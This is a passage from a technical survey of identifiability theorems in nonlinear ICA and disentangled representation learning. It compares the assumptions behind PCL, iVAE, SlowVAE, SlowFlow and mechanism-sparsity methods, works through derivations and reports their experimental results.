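where j runs from 1 to k. The functions Tᵢⱼ do not depend on u, and u affects the density only through the weights λᵢⱼ(u) and the normalising constant. A Gaussian whose mean and variance both depend on u has this form, with k = 2, T₁ = z and T₂ = z². The model learns T and λ from the data.

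Identification again starts from a ratio of densities. For two values u and u₀,

log p(x|u) − log p(x|u₀) = Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ)[λᵢⱼ(u) − λᵢⱼ(u₀)] + constant,

leaving aside the noise that iVAE adds to the images. The left side depends only on the data, so two models that match the data must agree on the right side too. If u varies enough, this determines all the Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) up to an invertible linear map and a shift. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) points out that this step follows purely from the exponential-family form and requires neither independent factors nor a smooth generator.

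Separating the factors requires further assumptions, and according to *I Don't Need u* (2021), it is enough that k is at least 2, the functions Tᵢⱼ are twice differentiable and the generator has second cross-derivatives. The factors are then determined up to their order and, in the words of *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), "a simple componentwise transformation". This guarantee, like that of Theorem 1, holds only if the model matches the data exactly.

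### Whether these theorems cover sparse transitions

Klindt and colleagues argue that this branch of research does not account for the sparse transitions they measured in video. They explain in an appendix why this applies to PCL and iVAE.

**PCL.** They write that uniform dependence requires the second derivative of the density of the changes to be negative, which holds only for α > 1. The condition is actually about the log density, since no density can have a negative second derivative everywhere. If G(Δ) is the log density of a change, then dᵢ = −G″(Δᵢ). For the generalized Laplace distribution,

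G″(Δ) = −λα(α − 1)|Δ|^(α−2).

For Δ ≠ 0, this is negative if α > 1, zero if α = 1 and positive if α < 1. At Δ = 0, it is infinite if 1 < α < 2 and zero if α > 2. Uniform dependence, read strictly, therefore excludes the whole family except the Gaussian, which is quasi-Gaussian.

Replacing |Δ|^α with the smooth function (ε + Δ²)^(α/2), for a small positive ε, removes the problem at zero and confirms the boundary that Klindt and colleagues give. The second derivative of −λ(ε + Δ²)^(α/2) has the opposite sign to ε + (α − 1)Δ², so it is negative everywhere if α is at least 1. If α = 0.5, it is zero at Δ² = 2ε and positive for larger Δ², so the condition fails.

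No other way of smoothing would help. If G is smooth and G″ is never zero, then G″ must be negative everywhere, so the tails can be no heavier than those of a Laplace distribution. A symmetric distribution of this kind has a kurtosis of at most 6, but the values measured in video were between 35 and 77. The first half of the claim is therefore correct.

The exact Laplace distribution is a borderline case. On either side of its peak, exp(−λ|z′ − z|) factors into a function of z and a function of z′, so the mixed derivative of the log density is zero. PCL still separated such sources reasonably well in simulations. One remedy is to compare frames two steps apart. The change is then the sum of two Laplace changes, with log density −λ|Δ| + log(1 + λ|Δ|) plus a constant. Its second derivative, −λ²/(1 + λ|Δ|)², is continuous and never zero. This remedy fails for α < 1, because the tails of each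 change are heavier than exponential, and so are the tails of their sum.

The appendix does not examine the 2018 auxiliary-variable theorem, which includes PCL's model as a special case. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that their theorem does not need uniform dependence, because it requires the learned coordinates to be invertible. Theorem 1 of Klindt and colleagues similarly requires the learned generator to be injective.

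The 2018 theorem does cover heavy-tailed changes, although neither paper gives the argument. Let u be the previous frame, and suppose that the changes are independent, with a smooth, symmetric log density G. The list of derivatives then contains G′(Δᵢ) and G″(Δᵢ) for each factor. Each Δᵢ can take any value, independently of the others, because the previous frame can have any factor values. The Assumption of Variability therefore fails only if some combination aG′ + bG″ is constant, with a and b not both zero. Since G′ is odd and G″ is even, aG′ would have to be zero and bG″ constant, which is possible only if G is quadratic. So the assumption holds for every smooth, symmetric distribution except the Gaussian, no matter how heavy the tails are.

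The unsmoothed distribution with α = 0.5 has a sharp peak at Δ = 0, which violates the theorem's smoothness condition. But the proof uses only 2n + 1 previous frames for each point, and the same argument works if these are chosen so that no change is zero. The argument fails for α = 1, the value SlowVAE uses, because away from the peak G″ is zero and G′ takes only two values, so the lists do not vary enough.

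Klindt and colleagues are therefore right about PCL's original theorem but not about the whole branch. For α ≈ 0.5, an earlier theorem had shown that the factors could be separated, although each could be recovered only up to an unknown function.

The second half of the appendix's claim about iVAE is that the exponential family allows the previous frame to change the spread of a Laplace distribution but not its centre. Sparse transitions need a moving centre, because the next position is most likely to be close to the last one. If z is the current position and u the previous one, the exponential family could only allow this if −λ|z − u| equalled a sum of k products Tⱼ(z)λⱼ(u), plus a function of z and a function of u. Subtracting the expression for one value of u from the expressions for other values cancels the separate function of z, leaving linear combinations of the same k functions Tⱼ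 and a constant. But |z − u| has a kink at z = u, which moves with u, so no fixed number of functions can produce the kinks for every value of u.

The same reasoning excludes every α that is not an even whole number. For α = 2, the expansion (z − u)² = z² − 2zu + u² contains only one product of z and u, and for α = 4 the expansion contains only three. The family can therefore contain a moving Gaussian or distributions with lighter tails, but no moving generalized Laplace distribution with α < 2.

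A possible reply from the iVAE paper is that exponential families can approximate any distribution, so the assumption is not very restrictive. With a large enough k, iVAE could closely approximate a moving Laplace distribution. However, the identifiability theorem applies only to exact matches, and a larger k also requires more distinct values of u. The claim about iVAE therefore stands, though it concerns what the theorem covers rather than how well the method would work. Klindt and colleagues also raise the practical objection that the available implementation needs u to take one value per stationary segment, which does not suit pairs of video frames.

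### Gaussian sources and Gaussian changes

Linear ICA fails for Gaussian sources, and Theorem 1 fails for Gaussian transitions. Klindt and colleagues describe the second condition as the first one moved to the temporal domain. If the generator is linear, the two conditions are the same. Subtracting one frame from the next gives

x₁ − x₀ = A(z₁ − z₀),

which is the linear ICA model with changes in place of sources. Linear ICA, applied to the differences between frames, recovers A up to the order and scale of its columns, as long as at most one factor has Gaussian changes. For a nonlinear generator, the difference between two images is not a linear mixture of the changes. That is why the proof of Theorem 1 first has to show that the map between learned and true factors is linear.

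The calculations also match. For independent sources rotated by 45 degrees, the quantity that showed the rotation was half the difference between the second derivatives of two log densities. PCL's (d₁ − d₂)/2 is the same expression, up to sign, but uses the log densities of the changes.

The factors themselves can be Gaussian at any one moment, as Theorem 1 assumes for the first frame. In that case, all the information about the axes comes from how the factors change over time.

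Gaussian changes prevent both methods from identifying the factors only when the changes have the same distribution in every direction. Linear ICA has long used unequal autocorrelations to avoid this problem, and a recent result provides another solution for nonlinear generators.

### Two noise levels instead of heavy tails

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics*, identify factors whose random changes are Gaussian. Their factors follow a stochastic differential equation,

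dz = f(z) dt + G dW,

where f(z) is the *drift*, the predictable part of the motion, and W is Brownian motion, whose steps are independent and Gaussian. The learner records x = g(z) in two environments that have the same drift but different noise. One of their examples is a bridge, whose structure stays the same while wind and traffic change how strongly it shakes.

In each environment, the noise must be independent across factors. Let rᵢ be the noise variance of factor i in the second environment divided by its variance in the first. The theorem requires every factor to have a different rᵢ. The learner doesn't need to know these ratios but does need to know which recordings come from which environment.

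Suppose the sprite's horizontal and vertical noise variances are both 1 on a calm day, and 4 and 1 on a windy day. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the noise still looks independent on the calm day. On the windy day, each rotated coordinate has variance 2.5 and their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so their correlation is 0.6. The rotated coordinates therefore don't fit a model with independent noise on both days. If the wind had multiplied both variances by 4, the noise in the rotated coordinates would have looked independent on both days.

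The full proof applies this comparison at every point. Over a very short time the drift is negligible compared with the noise, and any smooth change of coordinates φ is almost linear. If J is the Jacobian of φ, and Σₑ and Σ̃ₑ are the noise covariances of environment e in the true and learned coordinates, then

JΣₑJᵀ = Σ̃ₑ for e = 1 and e = 2.

If we rescale both sets of coordinates so that the noise in the first environment has variance 1, J becomes an orthogonal matrix. Because all the ratios differ, the second equation then implies that J is a signed permutation. J is continuous, so it must be the same signed permutation everywhere. The learned coordinates therefore match the factors up to order, scale and a constant shift.

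Like TCL, this method needs labelled periods with different distributions. TCL requires at least n + 1 segments for n factors, but here two environments are enough for any number of factors. The drift can also make the factors influence one another, so they need not be independent, whereas Theorem 1 requires independence. Wang and colleagues do not assume that the drift or the changes are sparse.

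However, the method requires the factors to move along continuous paths, with Gaussian noise at the smallest scale. A factor that stays almost still and then jumps doesn't fit this model. In the authors' synthetic experiments, the method succeeded and failed where the theory predicted. They also applied it to sensor data from the Hardanger Bridge in Norway, but not to video.

### Sparse factors instead of sparse changes

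David Klindt, the first author of the sparse-transition paper, has since studied a different kind of sparsity. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) ask when a network trained to classify labelled images recovers the underlying factors. Their model does not include time, and sparsity means that most factors are zero or close to zero in any one image, not that they change little between images. A parked car's position, for example, rarely changes but need not be close to zero.

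The labels play a similar role to the segments in TCL. Zhou and Klindt assume that the log probabilities of the labels are linear functions of the factors, up to a shared constant. Let n′ be the number of independent directions in factor space that affect the labels. If the network's representation has at least n′ dimensions, a perfect classifier must encode these directions linearly. With fewer dimensions, the best encoder is generally nonlinear. In an experiment with n′ = 8, nonlinear encoders did better than linear ones below eight dimensions, and both were almost perfect with eight or more.

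A linear mixture is still entangled, and the paper gives two ways to separate it.

- In the first, each label determines the distribution of the factors. The factors are positive and follow exponential distributions, whose rates depend on the label. If the network has exactly as many units as there are factors, its activations cannot be negative, and training favours small activations, then each unit encodes one factor.
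- In the second, the factors determine the label, and at most k of them are nonzero in any image. There may be more factors than dimensions. The factors are recoverable if the linear map from factors to representation sends no nonzero vector with 2k or fewer nonzero entries to zero.

The number is 2k because two vectors with k nonzero entries can differ in up to 2k places. For example, three factors can share two dimensions along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If only one factor is active at a time, the direction of the representation shows which one it is. If two could be active at once, the representation would be ambiguous, since (1, 1) could come from the third factor or from the first two together.

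In simulations of the first case, units matched single factors only when the factors were sparse and the activations were nonnegative. Non-Gaussian structure therefore helps to find the axes here too, but it is in the factors, as in linear ICA, and the labels provide the information that the other methods get from time.

### What fixed distributions add

The table compares the theorems that use time. None of them determines the order of the factors.

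| Approach | Assumption on the factors | Assumption on change | Distribution known in advance? | What remains undetermined for each factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear separation by autocorrelation | uncorrelated, linear mixing | every autocorrelation is different | no | scale and sign |
| TCL | independent, with one modulated function q | distributions differ between known segments in n independent ways | no | q(zᵢ) after linear ICA; in special cases a monotonic function |
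| PCL | independent and stationary | mixed derivative never zero, not quasi-Gaussian | no | an invertible function |
| Auxiliary variables | independent given u | u alters the log densities in 2n + 1 sufficiently different ways | no | an invertible function |
| iVAE, k ≥ 2 | independent given u | exponential family whose weights depend on u | only the type of family | a simple function |
| Klindt and colleagues | independent, standard normal in the first frame | independent generalized Laplace changes, α < 2 | yes, including α and λ | sign |
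| Wang and colleagues | may influence one another | Gaussian noise at two levels, with a different ratio for each factor | no | scale, sign and shift |

Theorem 1 leaves the least undetermined because it assumes the most about the distributions. Suppose PCL has separated the sprite's factors, but its first coordinate is an unknown increasing function of horizontal position, y = φ(z₁). If we know that horizontal position has a standard normal distribution, we can recover z₁ exactly by computing Φ⁻¹(F(y)). Here F is the distribution function of y, which we can learn from the data, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If φ were decreasing, the result would be −z₁. Only the sign and order of the factors then remain unknown, as in Theorem 1.

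Klindt and colleagues say that assuming a Gaussian distribution allows their stronger result. Any theorem that identifies the factors up to an invertible function of each one would become just as strong if it also assumed Gaussian factors. They also write that PCL would need a further step of linear ICA to get as far, but linear ICA removes only linear mixing and cannot undo a separate nonlinear function of each factor. PCL would instead need to know the factors' distribution.

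The assumed distribution of the factors may be wrong. Several of Klindt and colleagues' test data sets have uniformly distributed factors instead of normal ones. Forcing a normal distribution on a uniform factor stretches its extremes but lowers the usual score only slightly, since the correlation between the true and stretched values is still 98%. An arbitrary leftover function can lower the score more. If a learned coordinate equals exp(z) and z is standard normal, their correlation is only 76%, although the coordinate depends on nothing else. A score based on rank correlations would be 100% in both cases, because increasing functions don't change ranks.

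## Sparse influence between factors that depend on each other

Theorem 1 of Klindt and colleagues assumes that each factor changes independently of the others. This assumption fails when a robot can kick a ball, because the ball's next position depends on where the robot is. Other proofs allow such influences but assume there are few of them. If we draw an arrow from each factor in one frame to every factor it affects in the next, many of the possible arrows must be missing.

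### Few influences and few changes

Suppose a robot and a ball move along a line, with positions z₁ and z₂. The robot's next position depends only on its current one, the ball's depends on the current positions of both, and Gaussian noise shifts both positions at every step. Both factors then change in every pair of frames, but only three of the four possible influences exist: robot to robot, ball to ball and robot to ball.

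Suppose a coin toss at each step picks either the robot or the ball, and the chosen object jumps to the midpoint between them. If the robot is at 0 and the ball is at 4, one of them moves to 2 and the other stays where it is. Only one factor changes at each step, but all four arrows from current to next positions exist, because each object's next position depends on both current positions.

Missing arrows can identify the factors because mixing factors usually adds arrows. In the first example, let s₁ be the change in the robot's expected next position when its current position increases by one unit. Let s₂ be the same quantity for the ball, and c the effect of the robot's position on the ball's. The table gives the influences between the rotated coordinates y₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and y₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

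| | Influence of current y₁ | Influence of current y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| On next y₁ | (s₁ + s₂ − c)/2 | (s₁ − s₂ − c)/2 |
| On next y₂ | (s₁ − s₂ + c)/2 | (s₁ + s₂ + c)/2 |

A rotated model can drop an arrow only if the corresponding entry is zero at every position. Otherwise it needs four arrows instead of three, so a method that looks for the sparsest graph will reject it. This argument does not depend on heavy tails. However, the Gaussian exception to Theorem 1 reappears if both objects perform random walks. Then s₁ = s₂ = 1 and c = 0, so the rotated coordinates need no more arrows than the true ones.

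### Linear identification from sufficient variability

Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, turned this idea into a theorem. Their data are sequences of images, xᵗ = g(zᵗ) plus Gaussian noise, sometimes with a record of actions such as commands from a remote control. The *parents* of a factor are the earlier factors and actions that influence it, and its *children* are the later factors that it influences. Given the past, the factors are independent:

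p(zᵗ | past) = ∏ᵢ p(zᵢᵗ | parents of i).

Each conditional distribution comes from an exponential family, as in iVAE. In the simplest case, it is a Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean μᵢ that can be any sufficiently smooth function of the parents. The graph and the functions μᵢ and g are unknown.

The first step is a version of auxiliary-variable ICA, with the past and the actions as the auxiliary variable. For d Gaussian factors, there must be d + 1 combinations of past and action whose expected next states do not all lie in a flat subspace of fewer than d dimensions. For the robot and the ball, this means that the expected next states, plotted as points (μ₁, μ₂), must not all lie on one line. Any model that matches the distribution of the image sequences then satisfies

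z = Lẑ + b,

where ẑ are the learned factors and L is an invertible matrix. Both models have independent noise of variance 1, so L must be a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

The iVAE theory leaves a rotation undetermined in this Gaussian case, and the paper uses the case as a counterexample to full identification. Lachapelle and colleagues use the graph to remove that rotation.

### The graph condition

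Let J be the matrix of influences, whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of μᵢ with respect to the earlier value of factor j. J has a zero wherever an arrow is missing. In the learned coordinates, J becomes LᵀJL.

A second variability assumption requires J to change enough with the past for its values to span all matrices with zeros in the same positions. The proof can then treat each arrow separately. If the true graph has an arrow from j to i, and L makes factor i depend on learned coordinate a and factor j on learned coordinate b, the learned graph must have an arrow from b to a. Since L is invertible, each factor can be matched with a different learned coordinate on which it depends. The learned graph therefore contains a relabelled copy of the true graph, and is identical to that copy if it has no more arrows than the true graph.

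This allows mixing only under strict conditions. If factor i also depends on the learned coordinate matched with another factor k, then every parent of i must also be a parent of k, every child of i must also be a child of k, and every action that affects i must also affect k. Otherwise, the learned graph would need an extra arrow.

The theorem's *graph condition* rules this out. For any two factors i and k, factor i must have at least one parent, child or action that k lacks. Lachapelle and colleagues state an equivalent condition in terms of intersections of sets. If the condition holds, the learned factors match the true ones up to order, scale and offset.

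Their main example has a tree, a robot and a ball. The tree stays where it is, the robot can bump into the tree, and the ball can bounce off both.

| Factor | Parents among the factors | Children | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree position | tree | tree, robot, ball | none |
| Robot position | tree, robot | robot, ball | remote control |
| Ball position | tree, robot, ball | ball | none |

Only the tree influences the tree, the remote control acts only on the robot, and the ball influences only itself, so the graph meets the condition. It would meet the condition even without the remote control, because the condition always holds when every factor influences itself and no two factors influence each other in both directions.

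Two balls that can collide do not meet the condition. Their positions have the same parents and the same children, so the true graph already has all four arrows and a rotation cannot add any. An action that moves only the first ball gives its position a parent that the second lacks, but the second still has no parent or child that the first lacks. The condition therefore still fails, yet in the Gaussian case the action is enough to identify both factors, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The action prevents the first factor from mixing with the second, and a rotation that leaves one of two factors unmixed must leave the other unmixed too.

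Actions alone can also meet the condition, without relying on dependencies over time. With three factors, three actions are enough if each affects a different pair. The learner must know which action took place but need not know which factors it affects. Unlike the one-factor shifts of Ahuja and colleagues, these actions can have different effects in different scenes.

### Interactions that depend only on distance

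Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that realistic dynamics vary enough to satisfy their assumptions, and they construct a plausible example with the tree, robot and ball. However, some simple dynamics do not. Suppose the robot performs a random walk and pushes the ball by an amount p that depends only on the distance between them. The expected next positions are

μ₁ = z₁ and μ₂ = z₂ + p(z₂ − z₁).

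Then s₁ = 1, s₂ = 1 + p′ and c = −p′, where p′ is the derivative of p. The influence of y₂ on y₁ is (s₁ − s₂ − c)/2, which is zero at every position. The rotated coordinates describe the objects' midpoint and the gap between them. They need only three arrows, the same number as the true positions, and fit the data equally well.

The true graph meets the graph condition, so the failure comes from the lack of variability. Many physical forces depend only on relative position, so the problem matters in practice. A wall that stops the robot at a particular place would solve it, because s₁ would then vary as well.

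Lachapelle and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder with an on-off switch for each arrow and a penalty on the number of arrows. In 2021 they tested it on simulated data with 10 factors, 20 observed variables and Gaussian noise. It recovered the factors about as well as earlier methods without the penalty, and much better with a penalty chosen without access to the true factors. Most of the other methods recovered only linear mixtures of the factors. Those tested included SlowVAE and PCL, neither of which allows factors to influence each other.

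The researchers also tested the penalty on data that broke their assumptions. It still improved the MCC, though by less, except on data where the influence of past factors did not vary enough. One would expect this exception from the robot example.

### Arbitrary distributions and partial disentanglement

*Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2024) removed the restriction to exponential families. Without that restriction, the result is weaker, because each factor is recovered only up to an unknown invertible function instead of up to a scale and an offset.

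The newer theory also covers graphs that do not separate every factor. Suppose a scene contains the two colliding balls and a lamp whose brightness changes on its own. The balls' positions may remain mixed with each other, but neither can mix with the brightness, which has different parents and children in the graph. A user could therefore trust the learned brightness even though the encoding as a whole is not disentangled.

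Sparse influence can also help when the dynamics change. *Causal Temporal Representation Learning with Nonstationary Sparse Transition* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses it for sequences that switch between unobserved regimes. "Sparse transition" here means that there are few influences between factors, not that changes are heavy-tailed, as in the work of Klindt and colleagues.

### Influence within the same frame

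All of these models allow factors to depend on each other through the past, but require the factors' random changes to be independent. The position and size of a pedestrian's mask in video may break this requirement, because both change when the pedestrian unexpectedly steps towards the camera. These changes remain dependent even when the previous frame is known. Using the pedestrian's position in three dimensions instead of the mask's position and size might remove the problem.

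*On the Identification of Temporally Causal Representation with Instantaneous Dependence* (2024) allows factors to influence each other within a time step. Its condition uses a graph that links two factors, in the same frame or in neighbouring frames, if they remain dependent once all the others are known. The condition requires that no factor has a neighbour that is also linked to all of that factor's other neighbours. As in the graph condition of Lachapelle and colleagues, a factor can be recognised by connections that the others do not share.

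### Factors that are active only some of the time

A fixed graph cannot show that a factor matters only at some moments. In *Identification of Intermittent Temporal Latent Process*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a factory where some machine parts are idle during certain stages of production. In their model, a factor is *missing* at time t if the previous factors do not affect it and it affects neither the current observation nor the next factors. A factor is *active* if all three influences are present, and they assume that every factor is always one or the other. The learner does not know which factors are active, or even how many.

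Li and colleagues' first theorem separates the group of active factors from the group of missing ones. It assumes that the influences among active factors vary enough and that the learned model has no more active factors than the true one at any time. If the factors are also independent given the previous time step, a second theorem recovers each active factor up to an invertible function. The set of active factors may change over time or stay the same. Li and colleagues also built InterLatent, a variational autoencoder that penalises unnecessary influences on the observations and on the factors at the next time step. They report that experiments on synthetic and real data supported the theory.

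The definition of a missing factor is narrow. A pedestrian who walks behind a parked car no longer affects the image, but their current position still affects their next one. Their position is therefore neither active nor missing, and the theorems do not cover it. *Where Latents Belong and How They Flow* (2026) instead separates a factor's effect on the observations from its role over time. It also distinguishes between factors that only receive influence and factors that only pass it on.

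Li and colleagues assume that the generator is injective and that a missing factor has no effect on the image. These assumptions are compatible only if a missing factor cannot vary freely, because otherwise different values of it would give the same image.

### Influences that depend on the state

In *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026), Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues use a graph whose arrows can appear and disappear. Each arrow runs from a hidden parameter, such as a mass or spring constant, to a part of the state that the parameter affects. The learner receives the positions and velocities of objects directly, rather than images, and has to find the parameters, which differ from one recording to the next.

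If two parameters each affect a different variable, the true graph has two arrows. Replacing the parameters with half their sum and half their difference gives a graph with four arrows. But if every parameter affects every variable, all representations are equally dense, so sparsity gives no way to distinguish them. A parameter can be identified only if no other parameter affects all the variables it affects.

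One of their test systems shows how this condition can fail for the whole graph but hold locally. A particle moves in a plane with separate damping in the horizontal and vertical directions, and a spring pulls it towards the origin but goes slack when the particle is close.

| Part of the motion | Parameters that matter when the spring is taut | Parameters that matter when it is slack |
|---|---|---|
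| Horizontal | horizontal damping, spring constant | horizontal damping |
| Vertical | vertical damping, spring constant | vertical damping |

A fixed graph must include every arrow that is ever active, so in it the spring constant affects everything that horizontal damping affects, and the learned damping could be mixed with the spring constant. When the spring is slack, only the damping has an effect, which removes the ambiguity. If the system can move between the slack and taut regions, a learned parameter must keep the same meaning in both, so identifying it in one is enough. A parameter can also be identified from several local graphs together when none of them is enough alone.

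Baumgartner and colleagues learned the local graphs with SPARTAN, a version of the transformer. Transformers are neural networks that use *attention* to pass information between parts of their input. SPARTAN switches the connections between these parts on or off depending on the current state. Training minimises the number of paths through the network while keeping the prediction error below a set limit.

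The experiments compared SPARTAN with an ordinary network, an ordinary transformer and VCD, which learns one fixed graph, using eight random seeds for each. In two systems where a fixed graph is enough, VCD and SPARTAN both reached MCCs close to 100%. VCD recovered the parameters only partly for the particle with the slack spring, and failed for five bouncing balls, whose masses matter only during collisions. SPARTAN succeeded consistently in all four systems. The ordinary transformer also did well on the bouncing balls, possibly because attention already favours sparse connections. All the methods predicted the motion about equally well, so comparing their prediction errors would not have been enough to identify which ones had found the true parameters.

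### Systems in which everything interacts

Trenta, Massidda and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying ODEs from Unstructured Data with Causal Representation Learning*, object that sparse influence between factors is very uncommon in dynamical systems. They study ordinary differential equations (ODEs), which give the rate of change of each variable, and point out that each equation usually involves almost every variable. In the Lotka–Volterra model of prey z₁ and predators z₂,

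dz₁/dt = αz₁ − βz₁z₂,  dz₂/dt = −γz₂ + δz₁z₂,

both populations appear in both equations, so all four arrows exist. The Lorenz equations, a simple model of atmospheric convection, have three variables and eight of the nine possible arrows. The ninth also appears if the observations are some time apart, because the third variable affects the second, which then affects the first.

Looking for equations with few terms does not solve the problem either. Trenta and colleagues give the example

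dz₁/dt = −z₂ + z₁³ + z₁z₂²,  dz₂/dt = z₁ + z₁²z₂ + z₂³.

If z₁ and z₂ are replaced by half their sum and half their difference, each equation still has three terms.

They solve this by relying on sparse actions instead. They train the method of Lachapelle and colleagues on data in which an intervention occasionally changes one variable, and they supply the identity of that variable. The graph from actions to factors then has one arrow per factor, however dense the interactions between factors are.

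Even after this step, each factor is known only up to an invertible function, which can make simple equations look complicated. Trenta and colleagues therefore transform each learned factor separately to find the simplest equations. For prey, the true coefficients are α = 0.67 and β = 1.33. The better of two versions that used the method of Lachapelle and colleagues estimated them as 0.59 and 1.21, and added one small spurious term. Versions based on CITRIS, another method that uses known interventions, came closer.

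This answers the objection for experiments, but ordinary video contains no record of interventions, so sparsity has to come from brief interactions, like the collisions in Baumgartner and colleagues' work. That may be realistic for objects that affect each other only on contact, but it does not help with predators and prey, or with planets, which influence one another all the time.

### When the observations break the assumed structure

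Assumptions about how factors produce observations can also fail. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, start from earlier proofs that divide each observation into three blocks and assume that the blocks are independent once the factors are known. A chest X-ray can violate this assumption when the factor of interest is the state of a patient's lung cancer, because the depth of the patient's breath also affects many parts of the image at once. The "misspecified structure" of the title is this dependence between blocks, not a wrong graph of influences over time.

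The paper has one result for small violations and another for larger ones. The result for small violations is based on comparing the probability density of one block under different factor values. A violation blurs these densities, but if the blur is less than about half the smallest gap between them, the factors as a whole remain identifiable up to an invertible transformation. If the factors are also independent and each affects a sufficiently distinctive set of observed variables, they can be recovered individually.

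The gap condition is a serious restriction. If a factor varies continuously, so does the density, and its values normally fill an interval without gaps. The exact result therefore seems to suit factors with a limited number of distinct values better than positions or sizes.

For larger violations, the second theorem bounds the error in the representation as a whole in proportion to the size of the violation. Li and colleagues leave a similar bound for individual factors to future work.

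In simulations with three factors and nine observed variables, their method had the highest MCC of those tested when the violation was small. When the violation was large, the method's representation still matched the factors best overall. SlowVAE was among the methods it beat, but the 10,000 samples were drawn independently, so SlowVAE had no transitions to learn from.

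## Experiments on data with known factors

By 2021 there were three methods for learning factors from pairs of frames by assuming that the changes follow a Laplace distribution. Klindt and colleagues developed SlowVAE and SlowFlow, and Zimmermann and colleagues developed a contrastive loss. Scoring such methods requires data with known factors, so most tests use simulated signals or rendered images.

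### SlowVAE term by term

SlowVAE takes a pair of frames, x₀ and x₁. For each frame, its encoder returns a normal distribution over every coordinate, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Training maximises

E_q[log p(x₀, x₁ | z₀, z₁)] − KL(q(z₀|x₀) ‖ p(z₀)) − γ E_q[KL(q(z₁|x₁) ‖ p(z₁|z₀))].

The expectation of log p(x₀, x₁ | z₀, z₁) rewards accurate reconstruction of both frames. The KL term for z₀ is the same as in an ordinary VAE. It pulls the first frame's coordinates towards a standard normal distribution and equals ½(μ₀² + σ₀² − 1) − log σ₀ per coordinate.

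The KL term for z₁ contains the assumption about change. It compares the encoder's distribution for the second frame with a Laplace distribution centred on the first frame's position,

p(z₁|z₀) = (λ/2) exp(−λ|z₁ − z₀|).

For one coordinate, this divergence has the closed form

λE|z₁ − z₀| − log σ₁ − log(λ/2) − ½ log(2πe).

The remaining expectation is the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean m = μ₁ − z₀ and standard deviation σ₁:

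E|z₁ − z₀| = σ₁√(2/π) exp(−m²/2σ₁²) + m[2Φ(m/σ₁) − 1].

When a coordinate moves much further than σ₁, this expression is almost exactly |m|, the sparse penalty that favours the true axes. When the coordinate moves much less than σ₁, the expression is close to σ₁√(2/π)(1 + m²/2σ₁²), a quadratic penalty that favours no particular axes if all the coordinates have the same σ₁.

A calculation that is not in the paper shows that SlowVAE learns the axes almost entirely from the occasional large changes. With λ = 6, the KL term for a coordinate that does not change is lowest when σ₁ is about 0.21. At that value, rotating the axes by 45 degrees raises the sum of E|z₁ − z₀| over the coordinates by 21% for a change of (1, 0), but by less than 0.1% for a change of (0.1, 0).

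Klindt and colleagues simplified training by using the encoder's mean μ₀ as the only sample of z₀. They also trained on every pair both forward and backward in time.

To choose the settings, they tried random values of γ between 1 and 16 and of λ between 1 and 10. They compared the resulting models with a score that rewards settings whose runs agree with one another. The score does not need the true factors, which is a practical advantage because a user with real images does not have them. The best values were close to γ = 10 and λ = 6 on most data sets, so they used these for all 13.

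However, with γ = 10, SlowVAE puts extra weight on small changes and relatively less on matching the distribution of image pairs, so even unlimited data need not lead to the exact match that Theorem 1 requires. With γ = 1, the objective is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the image pairs. Because a KL divergence is never negative, a larger γ can only lower the objective, which remains a lower bound but a looser one. (Klindt and colleagues mistakenly state the condition as γ ≤ 1 instead of γ ≥ 1.)

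### Collapse on weak factors, and SlowFlow

SlowVAE can also fail to encode a factor that has little effect on the data. Klindt and colleagues showed this with two factors and the generator x = (z₁, κz₂), where κ scales the second factor. When κ was below 0.4, the encoder's output for the second factor collapsed to the prior and carried no information about it. The MCC fell, but the training loss kept improving.

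This happens because SlowVAE's objective balances reconstruction error against the KL terms. If κ = 0.3, leaving out the second factor adds only 0.09 to the average squared error, while leaving out the first adds 1. Encoding either factor to a given precision adds the same amount to the KL terms.

The problem became less serious when the data had many more dimensions than factors. With 20 factors passed through a two-layer network, recovery improved as the number of observed values rose from 20 to 200 and then to 2,000. This is probably because each factor then affects many values, so a model that ignores it fits the data less well. Images have thousands of pixels, but a factor can still have a weak effect if it changes only a few of them, as when a small sprite rotates.

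SlowFlow avoids the collapse by maximising the likelihood directly. It replaces the encoder and decoder with a *normalizing flow*, an invertible network f that turns data into factors. The log-likelihood of a pair is

log p(f(x₀)) + log p(f(x₁) | f(x₀)) + log|det J(x₀)| + log|det J(x₁)|,

where J is the Jacobian of f, p(f(x₀)) is Gaussian and p(f(x₁) | f(x₀)) is a Laplace distribution. (The paper's formula has the determinants inverted, which would be correct for a map from factors to data.) In the two-factor experiment, a linear SlowFlow recovered both factors consistently, including the weak one.

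An invertible network, or flow, needs as many coordinates as observed values, so an image of 64 × 64 pixels would need 4,096 coordinates to describe a handful of factors. Klindt and colleagues tried flows with more coordinates than true factors, but training was unstable. They therefore used SlowVAE for images and SlowFlow for simulations with as many observed values as factors.

### SlowFlow and PCL on 20 simulated sources

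One of these simulations repeated a test from Hyvärinen and Morioka's work on permutation-contrastive learning (PCL), which learns to distinguish consecutive samples from shuffled ones. At every step, each of the 20 sources equals 70% of its previous value plus independent Laplace noise. A random network with one to five layers then mixes the sources. The table gives the MCC in per cent.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
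|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCL | 99.8 | 96.0 | 95.0 | 91.7 | 90.2 |
| PCL with SlowFlow's network | 94.6 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 | 87.6 |
| SlowFlow | 99.7 | 98.7 | 98.2 | 97.5 | 97.5 |

SlowFlow's advantage grows with the depth of the mixing. Giving PCL the same kind of network did not help, so the network itself does not explain the advantage.

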